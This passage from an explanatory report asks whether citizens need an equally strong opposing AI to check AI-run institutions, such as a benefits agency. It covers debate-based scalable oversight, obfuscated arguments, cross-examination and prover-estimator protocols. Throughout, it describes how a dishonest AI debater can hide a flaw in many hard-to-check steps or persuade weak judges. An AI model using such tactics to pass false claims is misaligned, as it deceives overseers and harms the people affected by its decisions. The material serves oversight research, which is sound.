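# Whether citizens need an equally strong opposing AI to check AI-run institutions

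## What citizens are asked to check, and what "equally strong" could mean

An opposing AI looks for flaws in another AI system's work so that people who could not check that work alone can still judge it. Researchers study the idea as part of scalable oversight, which covers any method by which people supervise systems that outdo them. The best-known form of opposing AI is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems are trained to argue against each other while a human decides which of them won. The proposal was meant for training AI models, but the same arrangement could help citizens check a public body or a company that runs on AI. A second AI would challenge the institution's claims, and the citizens would judge. It is hard to say how good that second AI has to be, partly because "good" can mean several things here.

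### A city agency and its 10,000 cases

Suppose a city agency uses an AI to review 10,000 benefit cases, and the AI stops payments in some of them. The agency then reports that it was right to stop them.

The agency is invented, but it is close to a real case. Nevada's employment department has bought a Google tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A state employee has to approve each ruling, and reviewing the AI's work adds 10 to 30 minutes. At that pace, one person would need between 1,700 and 5,000 hours to review the city's 10,000 cases, or roughly one to three working years. Hearing the cases afresh, instead of only reading what the AI wrote, would take far longer.

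Claimants, watchdogs and councillors might each check the agency's report. Claimants know their own circumstances best, but each sees only one case and may not know that an AI decided it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people are often unaware of AI uses that affect their rights (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee also found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but no single body coordinates them, so a watchdog may exist without being clearly responsible for the case. Councillors can summon officials, but they depend on what the officials know. California's government reported in 2025 that it used no high-risk automated systems and a year later found six, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

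Courts have more power, but they rule on the point a lawsuit raises. In Arkansas, a formula replaced nurses in setting the hours of home care for about 8,000 disabled people. A judge ordered the state to stop using it because the state had not given adequate public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. That ruling did not settle whether the hours were right. Somebody also has to bring the case, as a think tank and a campaign group did in South Africa, where the High Court found the automated vetting for a relief grant unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

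An agency may not understand its own system. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the formula worked.

In this report, the judge is whoever decides whether the claim is right and cannot redo the work behind it. The judge can be a person, a panel or a weaker AI. Courts, council committees and a newspaper's readers can all be judges. The opponent is whoever sets out to find flaws in the claim, whether an AI, a person or an organisation.

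### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The hope is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Language models show a similar gap. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and their grades were correct more often than their steps were. *The Future of Facts* (2026) offers a plausible reason, which is that a verdict is typically one choice between "true" and "false", while an answer is a long string of choices, each of which makes the task harder.

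But Wei points out that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and the agency's report is much more like an essay than a sudoku, which is quicker to check than to solve. The agency can write "Our cut-offs were correct" in a few seconds, but checking that claim could take much longer.

Checking also requires somebody to have decided what "correct" means. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues, about AI-written answer keys, that verification takes little work only once the specification exists, and that a weak specification weakens every later check. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, and state workers decided which rulings counted as successes. That standard would allow 1,000 wrong decisions in the city's 10,000 cases. The opponent's task therefore depends on what the agency meant. One wrong case refutes the claim that every cut-off was correct,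 but if the agency meant nine in ten, the opponent has to establish an error rate, which is much more work.

The larger difficulty is finding a flaw, which can be harder than recognising one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gave the example of a large AI-written codebase. People are bad at finding the subtle bugs in it, but if another model flags a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is one. Suppose the agency's AI counts one-off back payments of wages as regular monthly income, and 50 people lose their benefits as a result. A councillor who sees one of those files, with the payslip next to the AI's calculation, can recognise the mistake in a minute, but someone has to pick out the file first.

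Some flaws do not appear in any file. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI tool that helped Colorado's unemployment staff draft questions for claimants. Staff using the tool did substantially better than the historical record, but no better in quality or speed than a control group that worked in the same test setting without AI. An agency that published only the historical comparison would mislead the public, even though the comparison was accurate. Any councillor can understand this objection once somebody has thought to ask about a control group.

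Debate is meant to supply that somebody. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The turns matter because an objection can itself be flawed. Suppose the opponent points to the back payment. The agency's AI replies that the claimant received the same sum three months in a row. The opponent then shows that two of those payments were tax refunds. A judge might have felt sure at any point in this exchange, but would have been wrong after the agency's reply. The debate should therefore run until neither side has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels confident.

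Consultancy is debate without the opponent. One AI argues for an answer, and the judge can question it. An agency whose chatbot answers councillors' questions about the cut-offs is running a consultancy. Experimenters use consultancy as the baseline for debate, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) assigned the consultant the wrong side half the time to test how well a judge resists a persuasive falsehood. An experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) let the AI choose its own side. Weak judges noticed a wrong choice much more often when an equally strong opponent argued back, though their overall accuracy was not always higher.

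Any such procedure can fail by lacking soundness or completeness. Soundness guarantees that the judge will reject a false claim, and completeness guarantees that whoever makes a true claim can defend it successfully. A council that disbelieved everything the agency published would have perfect soundness but be useless, because the agency could never show that it had done its job properly. The opponent is there mainly to improve soundness, but it can reduce completeness if it is good at making correct decisions look wrong.

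### Four kinds of strength

When a claimants' association wants to contest the agency's report, "equally strong" could refer to at least four scales. The association can match the agency on one and be far behind on the others.

By "equally strong", most people probably mean equal in reasoning ability, so that the opposing AI could spot whatever the agency's AI could spot in the same file. The association might get this quite cheaply by renting the same model that the agency uses. Its AI would then match the agency's exactly in reasoning ability but would see only the letters that the association's members bring in.

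It might also have the same model and the same files but less computing power. Suppose it can examine only 50 cases, drawn at random from the 10,000. The back-payment error affects one case in 200, so the sample has about a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of including at least one example. The agency's AI examined all 10,000 cases, including the 50 with the error. Theorists tend to state their guarantees in terms of computing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises one result in which an honest side can win with resources comparable to a dishonest side's, given an assumption about how stable the argument is.

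Citizens can also check an institution's records, if they can get them. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how reporters filed a records request and the city gave them several versions of the model, along with data on how it had evaluated real applicants. Without needing a stronger AI than the city's, they could then confirm for themselves that the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. De Liban, similarly, eventually worked out the Arkansas formula on his own. Such access is unusual. Magesh and colleagues note that studies of benefit decisions mostly have to rely on aggregates, such as the share of claims that each official grants, and their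 own case-level data never left the agency's secure system.

Records alone are not always enough. Smart Check scored people on 15 characteristics, and its designers had picked a type of model that people can follow. A large language model that reads case notes is harder to follow. Its records show what it decided and perhaps any justification it wrote, but an outsider would need considerable reasoning ability and computing power to learn much more.

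The last kind of strength is the power to persuade. In an experiment that *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes, AI auditors often saw a gap in the evidence straight away but gave qualified agreement once the audited side had explained itself, even though their reasoning was good enough. Skill at argument also differs from skill at the task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does not treat task accuracy as a sufficient measure of a debater, because one who has to defend a falsehood must argue consistently against what it knows and construct evidence for the falsehood. Institutions have the power to persuade even without AI. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* quotes a spokesperson for Arkansas who defended the state's formula as "much more objective" than the nurses' assessments. The claim was persuasive, but by De Liban's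 account the state had made no projection of how large the cuts would be.

### Is parity needed?

The case for parity goes back to the original debate proposal. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate relies on the two sides being roughly matched, because a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways that the weaker one cannot refute. They could easily match the sides by having one model play both, but citizens don't have that option. *Variation in Verification* (2025) provides some evidence that the worry is real. It found that AI verifiers became worse at rejecting wrong answers as the models producing the answers got stronger. The verifiers were GPT-4o and smaller models, all well behind today's, but the direction of the effect is what matters here.

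Others think a weaker opponent is enough if it is sufficiently capable relative to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate beat consultancy when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to verify instead of as testimony. Three of the five pairings of models met that condition. The tasks were code and logic problems that a program could mark, so the answers were easier to check than a benefits office's decisions. How strong the opponent must be probably depends on the kind of errors the agency makes. A far weaker AI could catch a misread payslip but might miss a slight bias spread over thousands of individually reasonable judgments.

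A third view is that access and incentives, rather than strength, decide most real cases. Arkansas and Amsterdam both fit this view. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall imagines asking an AI agent to file a complaint against the company that built it, and doubts that one can count on the agent to do so. If the agency and the claimants both rent their AI from one provider (the company that builds a model or controls access to it), they have equal reasoning ability, but that may not help the claimants.

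Some claims can be checked without an opposing AI. Anyone with the records and a simple program can find out whether every person whose payments stopped got a letter beforehand, or whether the published totals match the case files. The answer doesn't depend on how persuasively the agency argues. The dispute about whether citizens need an equally strong AI concerns the claims that can't be checked this way.

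*Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes the arms race that tends to follow when citizens get their own AI. Each side of a public process adopts AI because the other has, and any advantage is likely to be temporary. Brazil's courts brought in AI to triage cases and then faced a growing number of cases that people had filed with AI help. By one 2025 estimate, a fifth of the public submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already involved AI. According to the essay, the reliable winners are the companies that sell AI to every side. In the city's case, the agency would pay for an AI to decide claims, the claimants would pay for one to contest the decisions, and the agency would pay again for one to read the objections. All three payments would quite possibly go to the same company.

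This argument is about who collects the money, and it does not show that the checking fails. A claimant who recovers a wrongly stopped payment is better off, however much the provider earned. The essay allows that people who face an AI can use the technology to their own benefit, and a companion piece, *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), identifies hidden upsides in some of these contests. But the argument does count against parity as a standing policy. If citizens must match whatever the agency runs, the agency's budget determines theirs, and every upgrade on one side obliges the other to buy one too. The essay favours antitrust enforcement, human rights protections and publicly owned alternatives to corporate AI as remedies, all of which would change who supplies the opponent and on what terms.

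## How an opponent lets a weak judge check a strong system

An opposing AI helps citizens only if they can tell which side is right. Debate makes this possible even when the judge cannot redo the work in dispute. The two sides narrow their disagreement from a claim about 10,000 cases to a claim about one, and the judge decides that one.

### From a claim to a single disputed step

Suppose the city agency from the earlier example reports that 1,200 of the 10,000 people it reviewed had incomes above the limit. The true figure is 1,150, but the AI mistakenly counted 50 back payments as monthly income. A councillor has no time to recount. When an opponent disputes the total, the agency must split it into 640 in files 1 to 5,000 and 560 in the rest. The councillor checks that the two numbers add up to 1,200. If the total is too high, the number for at least one half must also be too high, and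 the opponent picks that half. The agency then splits that half's number in the same way. After at most 14 rounds, the dispute is about a single file, which the councillor can settle by checking the payslip.

The councillor has done a few sums and read one file, but the opponent had to count at least 5,000 files itself to know which half was too high.

Irving and colleagues use this procedure to settle how many prime numbers lie below an enormous number. There are 2¹⁰⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, too many for any computer to go through, but 100 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to one. The judge adds and subtracts along the way, then tests whether that number is prime.

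Debates can be this short because they follow a single line of argument. Neither side lists everything relevant to the question, and a side that changes its answer partway through loses. Without that rule, the agency could keep changing its answer, from 1,200 to 1,190 and then to 1,180, and the councillor would never get to a file.

The judge doesn't need to understand everything the debaters talk about. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater points to the first mistake in it. By calling it the first, that debater accepts everything before it, so the judge only has to decide whether one line follows from lines that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and they left the question of whether people can judge this way to experiments. But the judge does have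 to see what is in dispute. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden, and a councillor who isn't allowed to open the claimant's file is in much the same position.

### What a judge can decide if both sides play perfectly

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to find out how far the method could go in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. A slower program's running time might double with every extra symbol.

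Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. An adviser who supplies solutions extends its reach to the class NP, which covers problems whose solutions, like a filled-in sudoku, are quick to check. A lone adviser is less help with a claim such as "no better plan exists", because there may be nothing short to show the judge. A second debater fixes this, since it can try to produce the better plan. In symbols, the judge can now settle questions of the form

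∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that the first debater has some statement x such that, whatever y the second debater replies, the judge's program H rules for the first debater on question q. Further turns add further layers of "there is a statement such that, for every reply ...".

If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class is very large because a computer can reuse the same memory. For example, it can count primes by testing one number after another and storing only the running total, which takes a very long time but little memory. PSPACE also contains perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, as long as the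 description of the process at each moment stays small.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in a debate leads to the right answer. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" statements, and such a chain can be played as a debate. Similarly, an amateur Go player who could not choose a good move can still count the score after two professionals finish, and the score is evidence of which one played better.

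Perfect play means that each side makes the best possible statement at every turn, however much computing that takes. No AI does this, and Irving and colleagues call their results only analogies. They infer from the theorem that a weak judge need not limit debate, at least in theory. The difficulty then lies with the debaters, and for citizens mostly with the debater on their side.

### Cross-examination

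Halving can fail because the agency can make up its subtotals as it goes along. Suppose a claimants' association knows that the AI misread file 4,417 but knows nothing about the other 9,999 files. It steers the dispute towards that file. The agency gives the true subtotal for every range that contains the file and hides all 50 phantom cases in other ranges. When the dispute reaches file 4,417, the agency gives the correct figure for it and wins, although its total is still false.

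Cross-examination prevents this evasion. The agency first writes out the whole computation, with a result for every file. The opponent then points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Because the agency commits to every result before it hears the objection, it can't move the error elsewhere, and the association's one bad file is enough to refute the total. In practice, a published total is much harder for an opponent to challenge than a published list.

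*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes another check on debaters. Each side may question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate with one another. The copies have to give consistent answers, which makes a lie harder to maintain. This is easy to do with a language model, because deleting the earlier messages before asking a question is enough to produce a fresh copy.

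The one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran gives a rough measure of how much it helps to make a dishonest debater commit to an answer. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When one program argued for the right digit and the other had to name a wrong digit in advance and argue for it, the right digit won 88.9 percent of the time. That fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit. Neither program could fake a pixel, and both planned their moves with full access to the judge, so the results are better evidence about the rules of the game than about how AI systems argue with people.

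Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must look at, in the debate and in the original input together, to reach the right verdict every time the honest side plays well. They treat a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and puts out one. An AND gate, for instance, puts out 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The side making the claim writes down the output of every gate. The opponent either accepts this or names one gate whose output is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the judge then needs at most

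log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

In a computation with a million gates, the opponent needs 20 bits to identify one gate, since log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. The judge reads those 20 bits, the output that the first side wrote down for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. The total is 23 bits, about as much information as three letters of ordinary computer text. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, so a computation with a trillion gates would need about 43. The judge cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits in any debate.

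Checking one gate is enough because, if the inputs are right, a false final answer means at least one gate doesn't follow from the ones before it. The opponent can win by finding that gate.

The bound has conditions that an agency may not meet. The judge has to know how the circuit is wired and be able to look up its inputs, but an agency that rents a closed model doesn't have the wiring to hand over. The bound also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. When their power is limited, a dishonest debater can build an argument whose faulty step nobody can find efficiently.

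Much of a benefits office's work also requires judgment, unlike the work of an AND gate. An official may have to decide, for example, whether a claimant had "good cause" to leave a job. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such steps with a human-judgment oracle, which treats human judgment as a box that answers small questions but can't be opened. In their example, an AI reviews research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and estimates that three in four people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if roughly three in four of them see the flaw.

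The number of human answers this scheme needs does not grow with the length of the review, as long as small errors in the estimates cannot add up to a different conclusion. If a small shift in the raters' answers can shift the final result by about as much, the constants in the published protocol still require roughly 20 million human answers for one disputed step. Those constants were chosen for a proof and are probably much larger than needed in practice, but a city could not run the protocol as published.

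### Taking the opponent away

In the 23-bit procedure, the judge rules for the opponent if the gate the opponent names is wrong, or if the final gate, as written down, contradicts the claim. Otherwise, the judge rules for the side making the claim.

If the agency's AI makes a false claim about a million-gate computation, it has to falsify the output of only one gate, somewhere in the middle, and can then work out everything after it correctly. An able opponent tells the judge which gate is wrong, and the judge rejects the claim. Without an opponent, the judge has a million recorded outputs and no indication of which one is false. Since nobody has named a wrong gate, the agency wins under the rule and the false claim stands.

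The judge could check gates at random, but each check has one chance in a million of hitting the bad one, and to have an even chance of finding it the judge would need to check half a million. Or the judge could change the rule and reject anything that no opponent has tested. That restores soundness and destroys completeness, because true claims now fail as well. (Some computations allow single-prover proofs, in which one untrusted party convinces a weak checker without any opponent, but they work by different means.)

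An opponent that misses the bad gate doesn't help the judge. It either accepts the computation or points to a gate that turns out to be fine, so the false claim stands. In public life this may be worse than having no opponent, because the agency can say that its figures survived a challenge.

How often a mediocre opponent fails depends on the procedure. In cross-examination, an opponent that can check a random half of the gates will catch a single bad gate half the time. With halving, a dispute over a million steps takes 20 rounds, and if the error is in only one place, the opponent has to choose the correct half every time. If its mistakes are independent, an opponent that chooses correctly 97 percent of the time will reach the error in only 54 percent of disputes, and one that chooses correctly 90 percent of the time will reach it in about 12 percent.

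All this affects only one side of the guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness so that an honest side with a true claim wins against every possible opponent, including a deceitful one with unlimited computing power. Their soundness condition is that a false claim fails whatever its maker does, *provided that the opponent plays the honest strategy*. In theory, then, an agency that did its job properly has nothing to fear from a bad opponent. It is the citizens who lose when the opponent is bad, because what they need protection from is a false claim that passes. (The theory does assume a judge who checks the named step without error. A councillor whom a clever opponent can talk out of a correct conclusion breaks the completeness half too.)

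It also matters whether the opponent is still present once the AI is in use. In the 2023 scheme, people judge disputes only during training. Afterward, the AI's operators run the debate without human judges and trust its answer as long as the opponent points out no flaw. Irving and colleagues thought that after training it would be enough to take the AI's opening answer and skip the debate altogether. An agency could therefore truthfully say that its AI was trained through debate, even if no opponent was checking the AI's decisions about benefits.

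### One honest server is enough

Cryptographers studied a version of this problem before anyone applied it to AI. A company with a weak computer rents a powerful server to run a program and wants to know whether the result is right. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) had the company send the same job to several servers, and proved that the company can always determine the correct answer if at least one server is honest. They built a working version called Quin for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud services. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), added a method that needs only one round of messages but works for a narrower class of computations.

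*VerSum*, by Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes how a client can tell which server is wrong when two return different results. The client compares the two servers' states of the program halfway through. If the states match, the error came later, and the client compares them at the three-quarter point. If they differ, it compares them at the one-quarter point. The servers commit to these states with hashes, short fingerprints that in practice no two different states share. The client continues until it finds a step before which the states match and after which they differ. It checks that one step and from then on ignores the server that got it wrong. For a program of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The method works even if all the dishonest servers conspire, whereas a vote would fail whenever most of the servers were compromised.

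Van den Hooff and colleagues used a similar search to let small computers check results drawn from the whole Bitcoin ledger, which then held about 30 million transactions. Each computer must be able to reach an honest server, but it doesn't need to know which server is honest.

The client needs a server that is both honest and able to run the job. An honest server runs the agreed program and reports the result. It doesn't have to look for flaws, because it will dispute a false result whenever its own result is different. To settle the dispute, the client needs the server's state at the halfway point, which the server can give only if it has run the program that far. An honest server that is too small to run the job therefore can't help the client, and an able but dishonest one can do harm by confirming the false result.

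This looks encouraging for citizens, because the honest server doesn't need to be cleverer than the others. It needs the same program, the same input, and enough computing power to run the program on that input. If the city agency published its program and a claimants' association could lawfully get the files, the association could rent a server and find out whether the agency ran that program on those files. One such association would be enough, no matter how many contractors vouched for the agency.

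But rerunning the program would not catch the back-payment error. The agency's program treats back payments as income, so an honest server running the same program does too. The results match, no dispute arises, and 50 people still go without their benefits. In the work on delegation, "correct" means whatever the agreed program outputs when run faithfully. To challenge the program itself, an opponent has to notice that a back payment isn't a monthly wage.

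The assumption of "one honest server" also depends on the servers being independent. Van den Hooff and colleagues suppose that the operators all mean well and that an attacker might compromise or coerce some but not all of them. That is reasonable for a company choosing among cloud services, but less obviously true of a city where the agency, its contractors and its critics all depend on one provider.

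Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that this lets them influence what the judge believes beyond the question at issue.

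## How strong the opponent has to be in theory

Halving a disputed total works only if the opponent can tell which half is too high, and an opponent as capable as the agency's AI may still be unable to. Suppose the agency reports that 1,200 of 10,000 people had incomes above the limit, but the tax office then publishes a figure from which anyone can work out that the number was 1,150. The agency's AI only skimmed the files, and reading a file carefully takes so much computing that neither side can do it for more than a handful. Both AIs can now tell that the total is wrong, but neither can tell which files were counted wrongly. The opponent has to guess at every split, so it ends up at a random file and, because only 50 of the 10,000 files are wrong, wins one dispute in 200.

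Barnes and Christiano call an argument like the agency's "obfuscated" in *Debate update* (2020). Such an argument splits a false claim into steps so hard to check that nobody can efficiently find the faulty one, even though both sides may be certain there is one. Theorists have since looked for rules of debate under which the honest side can still win, and their proposals differ greatly in how much the opponent must be able to do.

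### A flaw that both sides know about and neither can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who wants to pass it off as prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but nobody knows how to do that. So the honest debater guesses, and almost always disputes a range that contains no factor.

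The quick test's clear answer doesn't settle the dispute for the judge, because the proof that the test works is also an argument with many steps, and the dishonest debater can object that one of them must be wrong. Each debater then claims that the other's argument contains an error, but neither can identify it. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

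Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could probably see that checking the proof is much easier than searching for enormous factors. Their worry came from having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

A debater defending a false answer picks a related statement that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts that the statement is true and that the answer follows from it. One of these assertions must be false, because a false answer can't follow from a true statement, but nobody knows which. The debater can then break up each assertion in the same way. If the debater chooses the statements with some care, ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions,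 only one of which is false.

Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped had around 30 steps before the maps were half complete. At the steps where the two sides finally disagreed, they differed at most over whether a step was nearly certain or 96 percent likely. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and few people can judge anything that precisely.

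Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would expose a flaw. Random checks work when the argument is short, or when it is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Debate can then settle only claims in the complexity class MA, rather than all those in PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of claims with a proof that a program using random numbers can check in polynomial time.

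They believe many important decisions don't have arguments of this kind, because experts often know more than they can spell out. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may rightly be 90 percent sure a payslip is forged, yet be unable to explain why in steps a councillor could verify.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to stop an agency from hiding a flaw in its argument is to make it write out every step. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this through cross-examination, in steps that a person could check. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to T × log T, which is not much more than working out the answer takes. With that much time, it can win even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power.

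Unlimited power doesn't help the dishonest side because its opponent reads everything. Suppose each of the agency's 10,000 decisions takes 40 steps. An opponent that can go through all 400,000 steps and recognise a bad one will find the error wherever the agency's AI put it. The opponent needs computing power in proportion to the length of the argument, but it doesn't have to be as clever as the agency's AI.

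The opponent also has to predict what people would say about steps that depend on judgment, such as whether a claimant had "good cause" to leave a job. The theory lets both debaters consult the human-judgment oracle freely, as if they could foresee every answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. An opponent that predicts poorly how a panel would interpret "good cause" will dispute sound decisions and let unsound ones pass.

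*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, gives a historical example of how much this can matter. Robert Moses wrote laws for New York State without ever holding elected office. He gave himself great power by placing a few key phrases in them, and the legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. The post proposes bringing an "equally legally-competent anti-Robert Moses" into the drafting. This supports parity in legal skill specifically, because an opponent that can't see what a phrase will do will pass over it, even if it reads every line.

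The drawback of the method is the length of the argument. An AI may reach its answer through shortcuts that it learned in training and that no person could check. Suppose the answer takes 1,000 shortcuts, and each needs 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. The AI could instead write down only the shortcuts and explain just the one that the opponent disputes. This takes 2,000 steps, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because if neither AI can tell which shortcut went wrong, the opponent has to work through the explanations of all 1,000.

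The post explores a partial remedy that lets the opponent give the other side related problems whose solutions the opponent has secretly planted. If the other side can't solve these, it probably can't solve its own sub-problems either. This remedy helps in some cases and fails in others.

None of this burden shows up in the judge's workload. In the later paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge has to read only a handful of bits, but that result assumes all-powerful debaters. A city therefore cannot infer how good the opposing AI must be from how little its councillors would have to read.

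### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving announced a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The July 2026 version of the full paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), corrects an error in the main theorem. The error came from how the earlier version defined a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in its supporting claims. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall chance of being true, instead of its conditional probability, which is its chance of being true given what is already known about the others.

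The agency's AI plays the prover and splits its claim into sub-claims. The opponent plays the estimator and assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a sub-claim and states whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. In the last round, a person decides. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the direction of that error correctly. It also earns smaller rewards along the way for catching inconsistencies in the estimator's answers between rounds.

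Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true and still reject the overall claim, because it is sure that one of the ten is false. To gain anything, the prover must show that one of those estimates is wrong. If it picks a sub-claim at random, it will usually pick a true one, where the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If it does the same in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore loses if neither side can find the flaw, whereas in the original game the opponent would lose.

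Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the effort that the estimator needs as comparable to the prover's. More exactly, they prove that a good enough estimator exists whose size is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels, and η is the slack that the theorem leaves in the prover's average score. With four sub-claims at each step, the factor q × 2^(3q) is 16,384. With ten, it is about 10.7 billion. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real estimator might need much less. But the word "comparable" fits only arguments that branch very little.

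### An opponent built out of the agency's own AI

The theorem assumes more than the estimator's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by "repeatedly playing Alice against herself", where Alice is the prover. They fix the prover's strategy and start with an estimator that assigns every combination of answers the same probability. Then they look for a simple test, consisting of a few questions to the prover, that distinguishes the estimator's probabilities from the truth. If there is one, the prover could use it to win points, so they shift the probabilities to remove that advantage and look for another test.

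This process provably stops after a limited number of corrections. From then on, the prover can't, on average, distinguish the estimates from the truth, so it can't gain by disputing them. To compute an answer, the finished estimator applies all these corrections in turn and has to consult the prover at every stage.

The opponent therefore needs to be able to run the agency's AI, or a system that gives the same answers, as often as it likes and on any questions it chooses. The agency's AI also has to stay the same, because an estimator fitted to one version is not guaranteed to work on the next. A developer that trains both sides meets these conditions, but a claimants' association with an equally good model from a rival company may meet none of them. Even if the association rents the same model as the agency, it may not have the agency's instructions to the model.

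Nobody can carry out the construction, because each correction requires the true answers, which in general would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but developers would have to find one by training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the estimator keeps up with the prover's current strategy.

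Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent throughout training. In a sample debate with a larger model, the estimates stayed near 50 percent at every level, even though the estimator could see the passage. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models were tiny by current standards, their debates were shallow, and they never tested obfuscated arguments. But the existence of a good estimator is not evidence that one is easy to train.

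The guarantee also holds only on average. Under the theorem's assumptions, the prover's best strategy is to answer correctly on all but a small fraction of questions. This is useful to a developer that wants an honest model, but less so to a claimant whose only case may be in that small fraction.

### Drawing sub-claims at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, require much less of the opponent. Their protocol handles the same class of stable arguments, but the opponent picks sub-claims at random instead of finding the flaw or estimating where it is.

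Their example is an AI that has done a piece of social science and defends a statistical assumption on the grounds that most published papers support it. Each paper is a sub-claim. The AI reports that two thirds of the papers are sound and support the assumption. If the overall claim is false, at most half of them do, so the AI must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6). Those misreported papers are all among the two thirds that it listed as supportive. An opponent that picks one of the listed papers at random therefore has at least a

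(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

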